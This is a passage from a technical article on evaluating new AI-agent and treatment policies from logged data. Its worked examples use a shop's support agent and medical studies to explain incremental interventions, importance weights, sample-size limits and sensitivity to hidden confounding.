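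The analyst still learns nothing about large refunds to new customers. The estimate is possible because the new policy does not make them either.

The importance weights are also well behaved. At each decision the weight is

δ / (δ × p + 1 − p) if the agent took the action, and 1 / (δ × p + 1 − p) if it did not.

The denominator always lies between 1 and δ, so both weights lie between δ and 1/δ. Suppose the agent escalates one type of customer 1% of the time. An analyst evaluating a rule that always escalates these customers must give each escalated case a weight of 100. If the rule instead doubles the odds of escalation, the weight is 1.98.

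Over a long task the weights still multiply, and ten doublings can produce a weight of up to 1,024, though typical weights are much smaller. The size of chance errors depends mainly on the average squared weight, which each doubling multiplies by at most 1.125. Ten doublings multiply it by at most 3.2, which is roughly like losing 70% of the log. Fifty could multiply it by as much as 361.

### Doubling the odds of escalation in the support log

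The shop's log contains 10,000 conversations in which the agent asked the clarifying question. Suppose the agent will now always ask it, and the shop wants to know what would happen if the odds of escalation doubled. For frustrated customers, the odds would rise from 1 to 2 and the escalation rate from 50% to 67%. For calm customers, the rate would rise from 10% to 18%.

| Customer | Second action | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Solved | Solved, after weighting |
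|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Not escalated | 90% | 81.8% | 0.91 | 5,670 | 5,154.5 |
| Calm | Escalated | 10% | 18.2% | 1.82 | 644 | 1,170.9 |
| Frustrated | Not escalated | 50% | 33.3% | 0.67 | 450 | 300.0 |
| Frustrated | Escalated | 50% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 900 | 1,200.0 |

The last column adds up to 7,825.4 out of 10,000, so the share of problems solved would rise from 76.6% to 78.3%. This estimate is more precise than one for a fixed rule because every conversation gets some weight. With plain importance sampling, its standard error is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the rule "escalate everyone". The estimated gain of 1.6 points has a standard error of only 0.25 because both policies are evaluated on the same conversations, so much of the chance variation cancels out.

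Kennedy recommends calculating the value for a range of δ, which produces a curve.

| δ | Frustrated customers escalated | Calm customers escalated | All customers escalated | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 14% | 75.1% |
| 1 (current policy) | 50% | 10% | 22% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 18% | 33% | 78.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 36% | 50% | 80.0% |

The result is a single curve, however many decisions a task has. By contrast, Kennedy calculates that with ten yes-or-no treatments, a simple randomised trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance that some sequence of treatments has no patients.

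### Errors in the logging probabilities

Kennedy shows that no estimator of an incremental effect can be doubly robust. The intervention is defined relative to the current odds of an action, for example by doubling them, so a correct outcome model cannot make up for wrong logging probabilities.

Suppose the shop's analyst wrongly believes that the agent escalates 25% of frustrated customers, when it actually escalates 50%. Doubling the odds implied by 25% gives a rate of 40%, lower than the true current rate. Even with a perfect outcome model, the analyst would put the value at 75.9% and conclude that more escalation does harm.

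Kennedy's estimator removes most of this error. It corrects the outcome model's errors by weighting, as before, and adds a term for the difference between how often the agent escalated and how often the analyst expected it to. In this example, the estimate becomes 78.7%, close to the true 78.3%. The correction is only approximate, but the remaining error shrinks quickly as the estimated probabilities improve. This error doesn't arise when the software records the probabilities itself.

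*Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (Schmidt and Wikle, 2026) applies the same correction in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis produces many plausible versions of the outcome model and the logging probabilities. Each version implies a value for the new policy, and the spread of these values measures the uncertainty. Flexible models need constraints to keep them from fitting noise, but these can bias the values or make their spread misleading. Schmidt and Wikle keep the models unchanged and add a correction to each value, calculated from the data with random weights.

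The correction was tested on simulated data where the true effects of incremental interventions were known. In a deliberately difficult version with 5,000 cases, intervals designed to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 88% of the time without the correction and 95% with it. These figures are for SoftBART, a model that adds together many small, smoothed decision trees. The mathematical guarantee for that model covers only a single decision and does not yet extend to an agent's whole run.

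Schmidt and Wikle also applied the method to statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, using survey data on 2,340 American adults. Young and healthy people have almost no chance of getting a prescription, so these data are poorly suited to estimating what would happen if everyone took statins. Estimated average LDL was 13 mg/dL lower under a large increase in the odds of treatment than under a large cut, while clinical trials typically find a reduction of about 39 mg/dL. Schmidt and Wikle attribute the difference to the milder intervention and the healthier population. Another possible reason is that the covariates they list do not include cholesterol before treatment. If doctors prescribe statins to people whose cholesterol is already high, this omission will make the drugs look less effective than they are.

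The same paper introduces the power tilt, an intervention that raises the odds to a power instead of multiplying them. Changing a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, does this to a choice between two tokens. Halving the temperature squares the odds. In the shop's example, squaring the odds would leave frustrated customers with an even chance of escalation but lower the rate for calm ones from 10% to 1.2%. Staff would then handle 16% of customers instead of 22%, and the share of problems solved would barely change, at 76.5%.

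Raising the temperature is riskier to evaluate because the weights have no general upper limit. For example, doubling the temperature raises an action's probability from 0.01% to about 1%, which requires a weight of 99.

### Shifting the action that the agent would have taken

Changing the odds of an action suits yes-or-no decisions, but many decisions concern an amount, such as a dose or a refund. Hejazi, Díaz and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Estimation of Modified Treatment Policy Effects*, describe interventions that shift the amount a case would otherwise have received. They trace these modified treatment policies to work by Díaz and van der Laan and by Haneuse and Rotnitzky. Haneuse and Rotnitzky wanted to know whether patients would recover better if operations were shorter. Each operation could perhaps take a little less time than it otherwise would, whereas it makes little sense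 to imagine every operation taking exactly an hour.

A simple version adds a fixed amount γ wherever there is room:

d(a, h) = a + γ if a + γ ≤ u(h), and d(a, h) = a otherwise,

where a is the original amount and u(h) is the largest amount that similar cases ever receive. The upper limit keeps the new policy within the range of the data. For example, suppose the shop's agent offers between 0 and 30 euros for a certain kind of complaint, and the shop considers adding 10 euros to every offer below 30.

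| Offer in euros | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Customers satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 70% |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 80% |
| 30 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 85% |

If the agent has no unrecorded reason for offering some customers more than others, the share of satisfied customers would rise from 65.5% to 77.5%.

To carry out this intervention, the shop could either ignore the agent's choice and draw an offer from the new probabilities, or wait for the agent's proposal and add 10 euros. According to Hejazi and colleagues, Haneuse and Rotnitzky showed that the average outcome is the same either way. The second method uses what statisticians call the natural value of the treatment, the value it would take if nobody intervened on it. In 2014, Young, Hernán and Robins studied interventions that depend on natural values. Díaz and other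 co-authors later extended modified treatment policies to series of treatments, and estimated how delaying intubation would affect deaths among COVID-19 patients.

When there are several decisions, intervening on one can change the natural values of later ones. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, define the natural value at each step as what the decision-maker would choose given the interventions already made. If the shop increases an agent's first offer, the customer may accept it, in which case the agent will never propose the second offer that appears in the log.

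Laurendeau and colleagues note that doctors' natural choices are hard to record when an algorithm makes the decisions, because a doctor whose choice has no effect has little reason to think about it. Natural choices are easier to record for software agents, because the system can log a proposed tool call before deciding whether to carry it out. A rule such as "check every proposed cancellation" is therefore an intervention that depends on a natural value.

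### Soft interventions in causal graphs

Computer scientists reached similar ideas through causal graphs, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph represents a structural causal model, a set of functions that determine each variable from its direct causes and a random term. Fixing an action replaces its function with a constant and deletes every arrow leading to it. A soft intervention replaces the function with a different one, so the action can still depend on other variables.

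Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, use smoking to illustrate the difference between fixing an action and changing its probability. Fixing the action at "does not smoke" describes a world without cigarettes, which no government could bring about. Higher taxes and stricter rules, however, might cut smoking by 90% among people under 21. Peer pressure would still influence who smokes, but each young person's probability of smoking would be a tenth of what it was.

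Their σ-calculus is a set of three rules for working out the effect of such a change from existing data. The symbol σ marks a quantity that belongs to the world with the new policy, and the aim is to rewrite everything in terms of the old one. In the shop's example, let F be the customer's mood, E escalation and Y the outcome. Mood affects both escalation and the outcome, and escalation affects the outcome. Ordinary probability theory gives

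P(y; σ) = Σ P(y | e, f; σ) × P(e | f; σ) × P(f; σ),

where the sum runs over both moods and both actions.

- The last factor is the share of customers in each mood. Rule 3 allows a change of policy when the formula does not condition on the action. To apply it, delete the arrows into E. The only path left between F and E runs through Y, which is an effect of both, and such a path creates no association unless one selects cases by their outcome. So P(f; σ) = P(f).
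- The first factor is the success rate for a given mood and action. Rule 2 allows a change of policy when the formula does condition on the action. To apply it, delete the arrows out of E. The only path left between E and Y runs through F, which the formula already holds constant. So P(y | e, f; σ) = P(y | e, f).
- The middle factor is the new policy itself, P*(e | f), which the shop has chosen.

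(Rule 1, for dropping irrelevant observations, is not needed here.) The result is

P(y; σ) = Σ P(y | e, f) × P*(e | f) × P(f),

which is the g-formula. Inserting escalation rates of 67% and 18% gives 78.3% again.

The calculus is more useful in complicated graphs, where the right formula is hard to guess and may combine ordinary records with an experiment on some other variable. A new policy may also use information that the old one ignored. This adds arrows to the graph, so the analyst must check the conditions in both the old and new graphs. Correa and Bareinboim report that Judea Pearl and James Robins overlooked this in a well-known 1995 example and reached a wrong conclusion.

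Suppose now that tone of voice, which the log omits, influences both escalation and the outcome. Rule 2 no longer applies, because a path through tone of voice still connects E and Y after the arrow out of E is removed. A second paper by Correa and Bareinboim, *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (2020), proves more generally that the effect of a soft intervention can be computed only if one could also compute how fixing the action would affect both the outcome and the variables that influence it. Studying a gentler change can therefore solve a problem of overlap, but it cannot remove confounding by a hidden cause. The bias shrinks as the change gets smaller, but so does the effect, and the estimate can still have the wrong sign.

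Recent work treats these interventions as one family. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists incremental interventions and modified treatment policies among several proposals and adopts Correa and Bareinboim's formulation as a general one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses soft interventions to analyze which variables a policy should observe. It also studies policies that take into account the agent's intended action, also called the natural value.

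### Description and prescription

Kennedy concedes that incremental effects are "more descriptive than prescriptive". They show how outcomes would vary if a treatment became somewhat more or less common, but they seldom identify the best treatment for anyone. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2022) add that a hospital is unlikely to admit patients to intensive care by random draw.

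The point about random draws matters less for software, since language models already act by random draw and engineers can adjust the probabilities. The other part of the objection applies fully to the shop. Doubling the odds of escalation sends 33% of customers to a human and solves 78.3% of problems. The rule "escalate only the frustrated" sends 30% and solves 81%. The incremental intervention uses more staff time and solves fewer problems because it also escalates more calm customers, who hardly benefit. The shop could not identify the better rule from the curve.

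A description can still be enough to decide something. McClean and colleagues estimated how death rates would change if emergency patients' odds of admission to intensive care rose or fell. Multiplying the odds by five gave a higher estimated death rate than dividing them by five, which fits earlier research suggesting that admitting everyone is worse than admitting no one. But the estimated death rate was lowest with no change, as one would expect if doctors already admit mainly the patients who benefit. A hospital that knew only the two extremes might have cut admissions, when leaving them unchanged was the better choice. The estimate assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both admission and survival, a strong assumption in an emergency department.

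A company faces the same kind of question when it can shift an agent's behaviour in one direction and wants to know whether that would help. The clearest case is choosing how often to review tool calls. If a random number generator selects half of all calls for checking, the company can estimate the effect of checking 40% by giving each checked call a weight of 0.8 and each unchecked call a weight of 1.2. The policy evaluated this way is exactly the one the company would introduce.

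A new prompt will not multiply the odds of escalation by the same factor for every customer. Once the prompt exists, however, the company can run it on the recorded histories and see how often it would escalate in each. Kennedy points out that if δ may differ between histories, the method can represent any stochastic policy for which the odds are defined. The company could then evaluate the actual prompt, and the result would help it decide whether to use that prompt. The curve for a single δ is more useful before anyone has written the prompt, when the company is deciding whether to pursue more escalation.

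Natural values can also lead to recommendations. Doctors notice things about a patient that no dataset contains, so even the best rule learned from a perfect trial may do worse than a doctor. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose "initiation regimes", which follow the doctor's choices until an algorithm would do better, and then hand over to the algorithm. The decision to hand over can depend on what the doctor was about to do, since that choice reflects what the doctor has seen. In theory, the best regime of this kind does at least as well as the doctor alone or the algorithm alone. But estimating it requires records of the doctor's intentions, and the trial they use as an example, which compared treatments for back pain in 630 patients, did not collect them.

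### When a new model is too different

Incremental calculations assume that only the probabilities of the chosen action change. If the shop replaces the model behind its agent, the wording of its messages changes too. The new agent might escalate at exactly twice the old odds and still annoy more customers with how it words the clarifying question. The log's figure of 30% frustrated customers would then be wrong for the new agent, and so would the estimate of 78.3%. This is a failure of consistency, and a bounded weight does not prevent it.

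The analyst could try to solve this by treating the full text of each message as the action, but the weights then become unmanageable. If a reply has 200 tokens and the new model gives each one a probability just 10% higher than the old model did, the reply's importance weight is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Weighting can therefore fail even when the two models assign very similar probabilities to each token. The analyst can avoid these weights by having the new model write one reply in a recorded conversation, which is a stochastic intervention at a single turn, but this doesn't show how the conversation would have continued.

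A staged rollout does not make the new model any closer to the old one. If 5% of customers go to the new model, the overall success rate is

0.95 × V(old) + 0.05 × V(new),

and V(new) is as unknown as before. The small share limits the stakes, because success rates must lie between 0% and 100%. The old logs therefore confine the overall rate to a range 5 percentage points wide, provided the two groups of customers do not affect each other. They do not show whether the company should expand the rollout.

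For changes that keep the same set of actions, the weights indicate how far the new policy is from the old one. A standard measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The shop's 10,000 conversations give an effective sample size of about 9,200 for doubling the odds of escalation, but only about 1,300 for escalating everyone, because the agent escalated so few calm customers. No fixed threshold separates a small shift from a large one, but the company can calculate this measure before it looks at any outcomes. The measure covers only the actions that the analyst chose to label, so a high value is not evidence that the two agents write alike.

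## Rare actions, long tasks and hidden causes as limits on what data can show

With 20,000 logged conversations, importance sampling estimates the value of the shop's new rule at 81%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. More conversations would shrink that error, but they would not help if the log had no examples of something the new rule does, or if a hidden cause had influenced both the agent's actions and the outcomes. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) distinguishes statistical uncertainty from causal unidentifiability. A company can reduce the first by logging more conversations, but to resolve the second it needs an experiment, a better record or an extra assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise argue that more data, memory and computation will not eventually solve every decision problem.

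### Actions that never occur in the log

Suppose the shop's current agent never refunds more than 200 euros, and a new agent would refund more than that in 8% of conversations. These large refunds might always settle the matter, or they might always lead to a dispute. The current agent would produce the same log in either case, because it never makes a large refund. The new agent's value differs between the two cases, so no calculation on the log can recover it.

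The log does put limits on the value. For a 0-or-1 outcome, it is the sum of two parts:

V(π) = S + M,

where S is the share of conversations that the new agent would solve using only actions that occur in the log, and M is the share it would solve after taking at least one action that does not. The g-formula gives S. It also gives m, the share of conversations in which the new agent would take an unlogged action, because everything up to the first such action has happened in the log. The log has no information about how those conversations end, so M could be anything from 0 to m, and

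S ≤ V(π) ≤ S + m.

If the new agent solves 80% of the other 92% of conversations, then S is 73.6% and the value lies between 73.6% and 81.6%. A log of a billion conversations would give the same eight-point range. If the new agent opened every conversation with an action the old one never takes, m would be 1 and the range would run from 0% to 100%.

Only an assumption can narrow the range. A regression fitted to refunds of up to 200 euros will predict the result of a 300-euro refund, but the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A longer log does help when an action is merely rare. If the agent makes a large refund once in 10,000 conversations, the shop's log contains about two examples, but a log of 20 million conversations would contain about 2,000.

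*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) studies new actions, such as newly developed drugs. It proposes running the new policy for a short time and using old records to predict the rest. This requires an assumption, because two policies might pass through the same states until the last step, where one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing. The paper assumes that, given what happened in the first few steps, the expected remaining reward is the same under the old and new policies. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, the method could determine from only the first 10% of the treatment period whether a new policy would beat the old one, even where the assumption might not hold exactly. The shop could let the new agent handle the opening of some real conversations and predict the endings from old ones, but the method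 would miss any large refunds that come near the end.

### Long runs rarely match a new policy

An agent may take every action often and still almost never take a whole series in the required order. Suppose it makes each yes-or-no decision by coin flip, and the shop wants the value of a rule that fixes every choice. A logged run matches the rule at all T decisions with probability (1/2)^T, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten decisions and about 1 in a million for twenty. The shop's 20,000 runs would include about 20 matches for the ten-step rule and probably none for the twenty-step rule. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the curse of horizon.

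The problem is much worse when the actions are tokens of text. Statisticians measure the difference between two models by the average natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, in units called nats. At 0.1 nats per token, the probabilities typically differ by about 10% in one direction, or by more at a few tokens. Over a 500-token reply, the logarithms add up to about 50, so a typical logged reply has a weight near e^−50, or 2 in 10^22. The average weight over all possible replies is still exactly 1, but almost all of that average comes from replies with enormous weights, which the old model would practically never write.

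Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the number of logged runs needed is roughly

n ≈ e^D,

where D is the average logarithm of the weight when the runs come from the target policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In the coin-flip example, D is T × log 2, so the formula gives 2^T, the same answer as counting. For the 500-token reply, if the difference is 0.1 nats per token in this direction too, the log would need about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, replies. With far fewer, the average weight will usually be well below 1, which an analyst can check.

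Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for rare events that matters for safety. If a kind of harmful run occurs once in a million logged runs, estimating its frequency under the new policy requires at least about a million logged runs, even if the new policy would cause it often. The estimate requires more runs if the harmful runs would look different under the two policies. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this result into a single necessary and sufficient condition.

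### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of runs of the target policy itself that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted log. Nobody can usually compute it exactly, so analysts use the formula from the shop's escalation example, (Σw)² / Σw². In large samples this is close to

n / (1 + variance of the weights).

For the ten-step coin-flip rule, it gives 20,000 / 1,024, or about 20, which is also the number of matching runs.

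Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the approximation used for effective sample size can be badly wrong. It never falls below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance and is worthless. It also ignores the outcome, so its value for a given log is the same whether the analyst is studying ordinary success or a rare disaster.

For example, suppose a new agent would delete the customer's account in 1% of conversations, while the old agent does so once in a million. A log of 20,000 conversations from the old agent has a 98% chance of containing no deletions. In that case, every conversation gets a weight of 0.99, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 20,000, the maximum. With the true variance of the weights, it would give about 200. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.99 instead of 1.

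### Lower bounds on the error

The lower bound that Jiang and Li prove for unbiased estimators, which applies when the whole history may matter, depends on the same products of ratios. With n runs, the variance is at least

(1/n) × Σ E[ρ²_{1:t−1} × Var(V(H_t))].

The sum covers every point at which new information arrives, including the final outcome. The term ρ_{1:t−1} is the product of the ratios for all earlier decisions, and Var(V(H_t)) measures how much the new information changes the expected result.

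Suppose a coin-flip agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, and nothing before the end of a run predicts whether it will succeed. The outcome then has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a ten-step rule, the average squared product is 1,024, so with 20,000 runs the standard error is at least 9 percentage points. For a twenty-step rule, it is at least 290 points, which exceeds the 0-to-100 range of possible success rates.

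An analyst can get below this limit by making more assumptions, such as that outcomes follow a simple regression. Jiang and Li object that each assumption makes the result less credible.

Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, show that many methods fail on long tasks even when the analyst knows exactly how the environment works. In their example, an agent repeatedly goes left or right, and it succeeds if its last choice is left and fails if it is right. The logging policy picks left or right with equal probability at each step. Two target policies go left until the last step, when one goes left again and the other goes right. After any history that contains a right turn, the two policies act identically. One policy always succeeds and the other always fails, but they make the same choices on every recorded history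 unless the log includes a run that went left at every step before the last. Recording such a run takes about 2^H runs for a task with H steps.

This result applies to every method that checks only what the target policy would do in recorded histories, including importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. Here the analyst could run both policies in the known environment. A language model can respond to any history, so an analyst could do the same for AI agents with a good enough model of their environment. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains such a model on logged runs.

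Zhang and Jiang prove that a fitted environment model can succeed without an exponential amount of data under three demanding conditions: the true environment is among the candidate models, the log covers enough situations, and the observations reveal enough about whatever is hidden. The guarantee can fail if the candidates include, in place of the true environment, only a model that behaves identically but represents the hidden states differently.

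### Weighting states or single steps

Liu and colleagues avoid the product of ratios by weighting situations instead of whole runs. They consider tasks with a reward at every step and write the average reward as

V(π) = E[w(s) × π(a | s)/μ(a | s) × r].

Here s is the current state, r is the reward, and w(s) is how often the target policy visits that state relative to the logging policy. In their example, an agent moves around a circle, going clockwise 90% of the time under the logging policy and anticlockwise 90% of the time under the target policy. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 9 or 1/9, which soon makes the weights useless. But both policies visit every position equally often, so w(s) is 1 and each reward needs only the ratio for its own step.

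In most problems w(s) is unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it by requiring that the weighted flow into each state match that state's weight, as it must if the new policy runs for a long time. The method assumes that the log includes every state the new policy would visit, and that the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. In a conversation, only the whole transcript is certain to contain all of that information. But Zhang and Jiang note that if the state is the whole transcript, its weight is again the product of all the ratios. The shop would have to reduce each conversation to a few facts, such as the order's status, the customer's mood and the offers made so far, and assume that these are enough to predict what comes next.

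Engineers training language models face a similar problem because they often train on replies from a slightly older version of the model. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common remedies. One limits the ratio for each token, and the other replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean. For the 500-token reply, the geometric mean turns a weight of e^−50 into 0.90. The paper also shows that any adjustment of the whole reply's weight amounts to averaging over a distribution of replies other than the new model's. This is acceptable in training if the model still improves, but an evaluation would end up estimating the value of a policy that nobody plans to use.

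A third option is to give each action its own ratio and leave the recorded histories unweighted. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), another training method, takes this approach and limits the resulting error to

2A × (ε_1 + … + ε_T)²,

where ε_t is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of actions at step t, and A limits how much a single action can change the expected outcome. If A is 1 and the models differ by 1 percentage point at each step, the error is at most 2 percentage points after ten steps. After a hundred steps the limit is 200 points, which is no limit at all.

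### How far small changes of policy help

The weights of a stochastic intervention still multiply across decisions, and doubling the odds at each of ten decisions raises the average squared weight by a factor of up to 3.2. To stay within the same limit, the shop could raise the odds by only 36% at each of 50 decisions, or 10% at each of 500. The largest change it can study within that limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions.

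Another approach is to mix the new policy with the old one. Jiang and Li did this in their experiments and noted that more mixing tends to make evaluation easier but produces a more conservative policy. In the coin-flip log, suppose that at each of twenty decisions the agent follows the fixed rule with probability 25% and otherwise flips a coin. The average squared weight falls from about a million to 3.4, so the 20,000 logged runs give about as much information as 6,000 runs of the mixed policy. But the mixed policy would follow the rule at all twenty steps only once in 12,000 runs, so its value is a poor guide to the rule's value.

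### Hidden causes when the agent is a program

The calculations so far assume that the log contains every common cause of actions and outcomes, but medical records often omit some. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and little of this reaches the record. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay a diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and also make the patient more likely to die.

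Hidden confounding is less of a problem when an AI agent chooses the actions. The agent's next action depends only on its input and a random draw, so a customer's anger can affect the action only by changing the input. If the log contains the complete input, it records everything about the customer that could influence the action, and sequential exchangeability holds. Customers may still have hidden traits that affect the outcome, but these do not invalidate the g-formula, for the same reason that the HIV patients' unmeasured immune damage did not.

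The analyst still has to use the complete input. Suppose the agent escalates when a customer mentions a lawyer, but the analyst reduces each transcript to "calm" or "frustrated". The mention of a lawyer then acts as a hidden cause even though it is in the log. Importance weighting avoids this problem if the system records the probability the agent gave each action, since that probability already reflects the full text. An outcome model fitted only to the reduced labels can still give biased estimates because the labels omit the mention of a lawyer.

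When an agent always gives the same response to the same input, hidden causes also cannot affect its response except through that input, but its log lacks overlap with any policy that would respond differently.

Hidden causes can return in several ways. Users may choose a model for reasons that also affect how they rate it, a problem Jin and Syrgkanis study. The logging system may save only the last 20 messages when the agent read 60. The agent may consult notes from a customer's earlier visits that nobody stored with the conversation. A staff member may rewrite the agent's draft after a phone call with the customer, so the message in the log partly reflects the call. Namkoong and colleagues observe that even automated policies in technology companies depend on unlogged features. A company can fix much of this by saving the exact input, the probabilities and the draft before any edits, but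 it can't log a user's private reasons for choosing a model.

### Small biases compound over many decisions

Namkoong and colleagues measure the strength of a hidden cause by Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which it can change the odds of an action among cases with the same recorded history. Γ = 1 means there is no confounding, and Γ = 2 means the hidden cause can at most double the odds.

They use an example in which the actions have no effect. In the shop version, half of the customers are easygoing, and the shop always solves their problems but never solves the others'. At each step a supervisor may join the conversation, and is slightly more likely to do so when the customer is easygoing. With Γ = 1.2, the probability of joining is 52.3% for easygoing customers and 47.7% for the others. The true value of "always join" is 50%, however many steps there are. The table shows what standard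 methods would estimate with unlimited data.

| Decisions | Estimate if Γ = 1.2 | Estimate if Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 59% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |
| 10 | 71% | 97% |
| 20 | 86% | 99.9% |

If the supervisor joined at every decision in a run, the customer was probably easygoing, and that probability rises with the number of decisions, T. Among such runs, the ratio of easygoing customers to others is Γ^(T/2), which grows exponentially with T. A bias too small to matter in one decision can therefore make a useless policy look excellent over twenty decisions.

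### Computing a sensitivity bound

A sensitivity analysis calculates the range of values a policy could have if the strength of hidden causes stays within a chosen limit, Γ. Namkoong and colleagues focus on cases where a hidden cause affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. The shop's log is simple enough that the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose that staff, not a random number generator, decided which customers to escalate, and that tone of voice may have influenced them.

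Among frustrated customers who got the clarifying question, staff escalated half, and 60% of those had their problem solved. To find the value of escalating everyone in this group, the shop needs to know how often escalation would have worked for the other half. Call this q. If tone of voice changes the odds of escalation by a factor of at most Γ, the odds of success in the two halves can also differ by at most that factor. Odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 therefore become anything from 0.75 to 3 when Γ = 2, which puts q between 43% and 75%. The success rate for the whole group is

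0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × q,

so it lies between 51% and 68%. The same steps give a range for escalating none of these customers.

| Limit on the hidden cause | Success if all are escalated | Success if none are escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Γ = 1.5 | 55–65% | 26–35% |
| Γ = 2 | 51–68% | 24–38% |
| Γ = 3.5 | 45–72% | 20–45% |
| No limit | 30–80% | 15–65% |

The two ranges first touch at Γ = 3.5, the kind of threshold that Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity. At that strength, tone of voice could explain the whole difference between escalated and unescalated customers, and escalation might have no effect. Judging whether so strong an influence is plausible requires knowing how the staff work.

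The last row assumes only that success rates lie between 0% and 100%. Namkoong and colleagues credit bounds of this kind to Charles Manski and note that they are too wide to establish which action is better. Such bounds can still show that a simulator is wrong. For sequences of decisions, Taufiq derives bounds that hold under any amount of confounding and uses them to test "digital twins", computer models of a real system such as a patient's body. For the shop, a simulator that predicted 85% success from escalating every frustrated customer would be wrong, regardless of how staff had chosen whom to escalate.

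For the complete new rule, with calm customers included, the range at Γ = 2 is 77.9% to 83.6%. Even the lower end is above the 76.6% the shop achieves now when it asks the question. A cruder method, which divides every importance weight by Γ, gives a lower bound of 40.5%. Namkoong and colleagues found a similar contrast in a sepsis simulator when comparing giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. Their bounds could rank the two policies up to Γ = 5.6, and the crude ones only up to 1.75. They also report that lack of overlap made estimation difficult beyond about ten steps.

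Other work allows hidden causes to affect more than one decision. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds for processes that continue indefinitely and demonstrate them on a simple grid. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) considers a hidden part of the situation that can change in response to the agent's actions, as a customer's patience might.

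### Using indirect measurements of a hidden cause

Proxy-variable methods try to recover the exact value instead of a range. They need two indirect measurements of the hidden cause. Suppose half of the customers who phone the shop are furious, but the log does not record which ones. A supervisor takes over 75% of calls from furious customers and 25% of the others. Takeovers solve the problem for 40% of furious customers and 80% of the others, so taking over every call would solve 60% of problems. In the log, takeovers succeed only 50% of the time, because most of them involve furious customers.

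The log does record whether the customer's earlier email contained an exclamation mark, as it did for 80% of furious customers and 20% of the rest. Adjusting for the exclamation mark alone raises the estimate only to 53%, because it is an imperfect sign of anger. The second measurement is how long the customer waited. The table shows the supervisor's calls.

| Wait | Emails with an exclamation mark | Problems solved |
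|---|---|---|
| Long | 72.5% | 45% |
| Short | 53.75% | 57.5% |

The analyst looks for two scores, b_1 for customers who used an exclamation mark and b_0 for those who did not, that reproduce both success rates:

0.725 × b_1 + 0.275 × b_0 = 0.45

0.5375 × b_1 + 0.4625 × b_0 = 0.575

The solution, b_1 = 0.267 and b_0 = 0.933, is called a bridge function. Its scores correctly predict the average result of a takeover for furious customers and for the others, although the analyst never learns who is furious. Half of all customers used an exclamation mark, so the estimated value of always taking over is 0.5 × 0.267 + 0.5 × 0.933 = 60%, which is correct.

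This works only if the waiting time affects the supervisor's choice and the outcome solely through the customer's anger, and if the exclamation mark has no direct connection with either. An evaluator cannot prove these conditions from the log. The measurements must also be informative enough to make the two equations clearly different, because nearly identical equations would turn small sampling errors into large errors in the scores.

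*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. Its method estimates one bridge function for outcomes and another for weights, then combines them in a doubly robust estimate. According to Zhang and Jiang, such methods assume that the logged actions depend only on the hidden state. This may be roughly true of an experienced supervisor who responds to the customer's real mood, but not of a language model, whose actions depend on the text it has read.

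## Hospital records and learned treatment policies for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Every few hours they must decide how much of each to give, and clinical guidelines leave much of this to their judgment. Since at least 2017, researchers have used hospital records to learn better dosing policies and to estimate, from those records alone, how well the policies would work.

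### The AI Clinician

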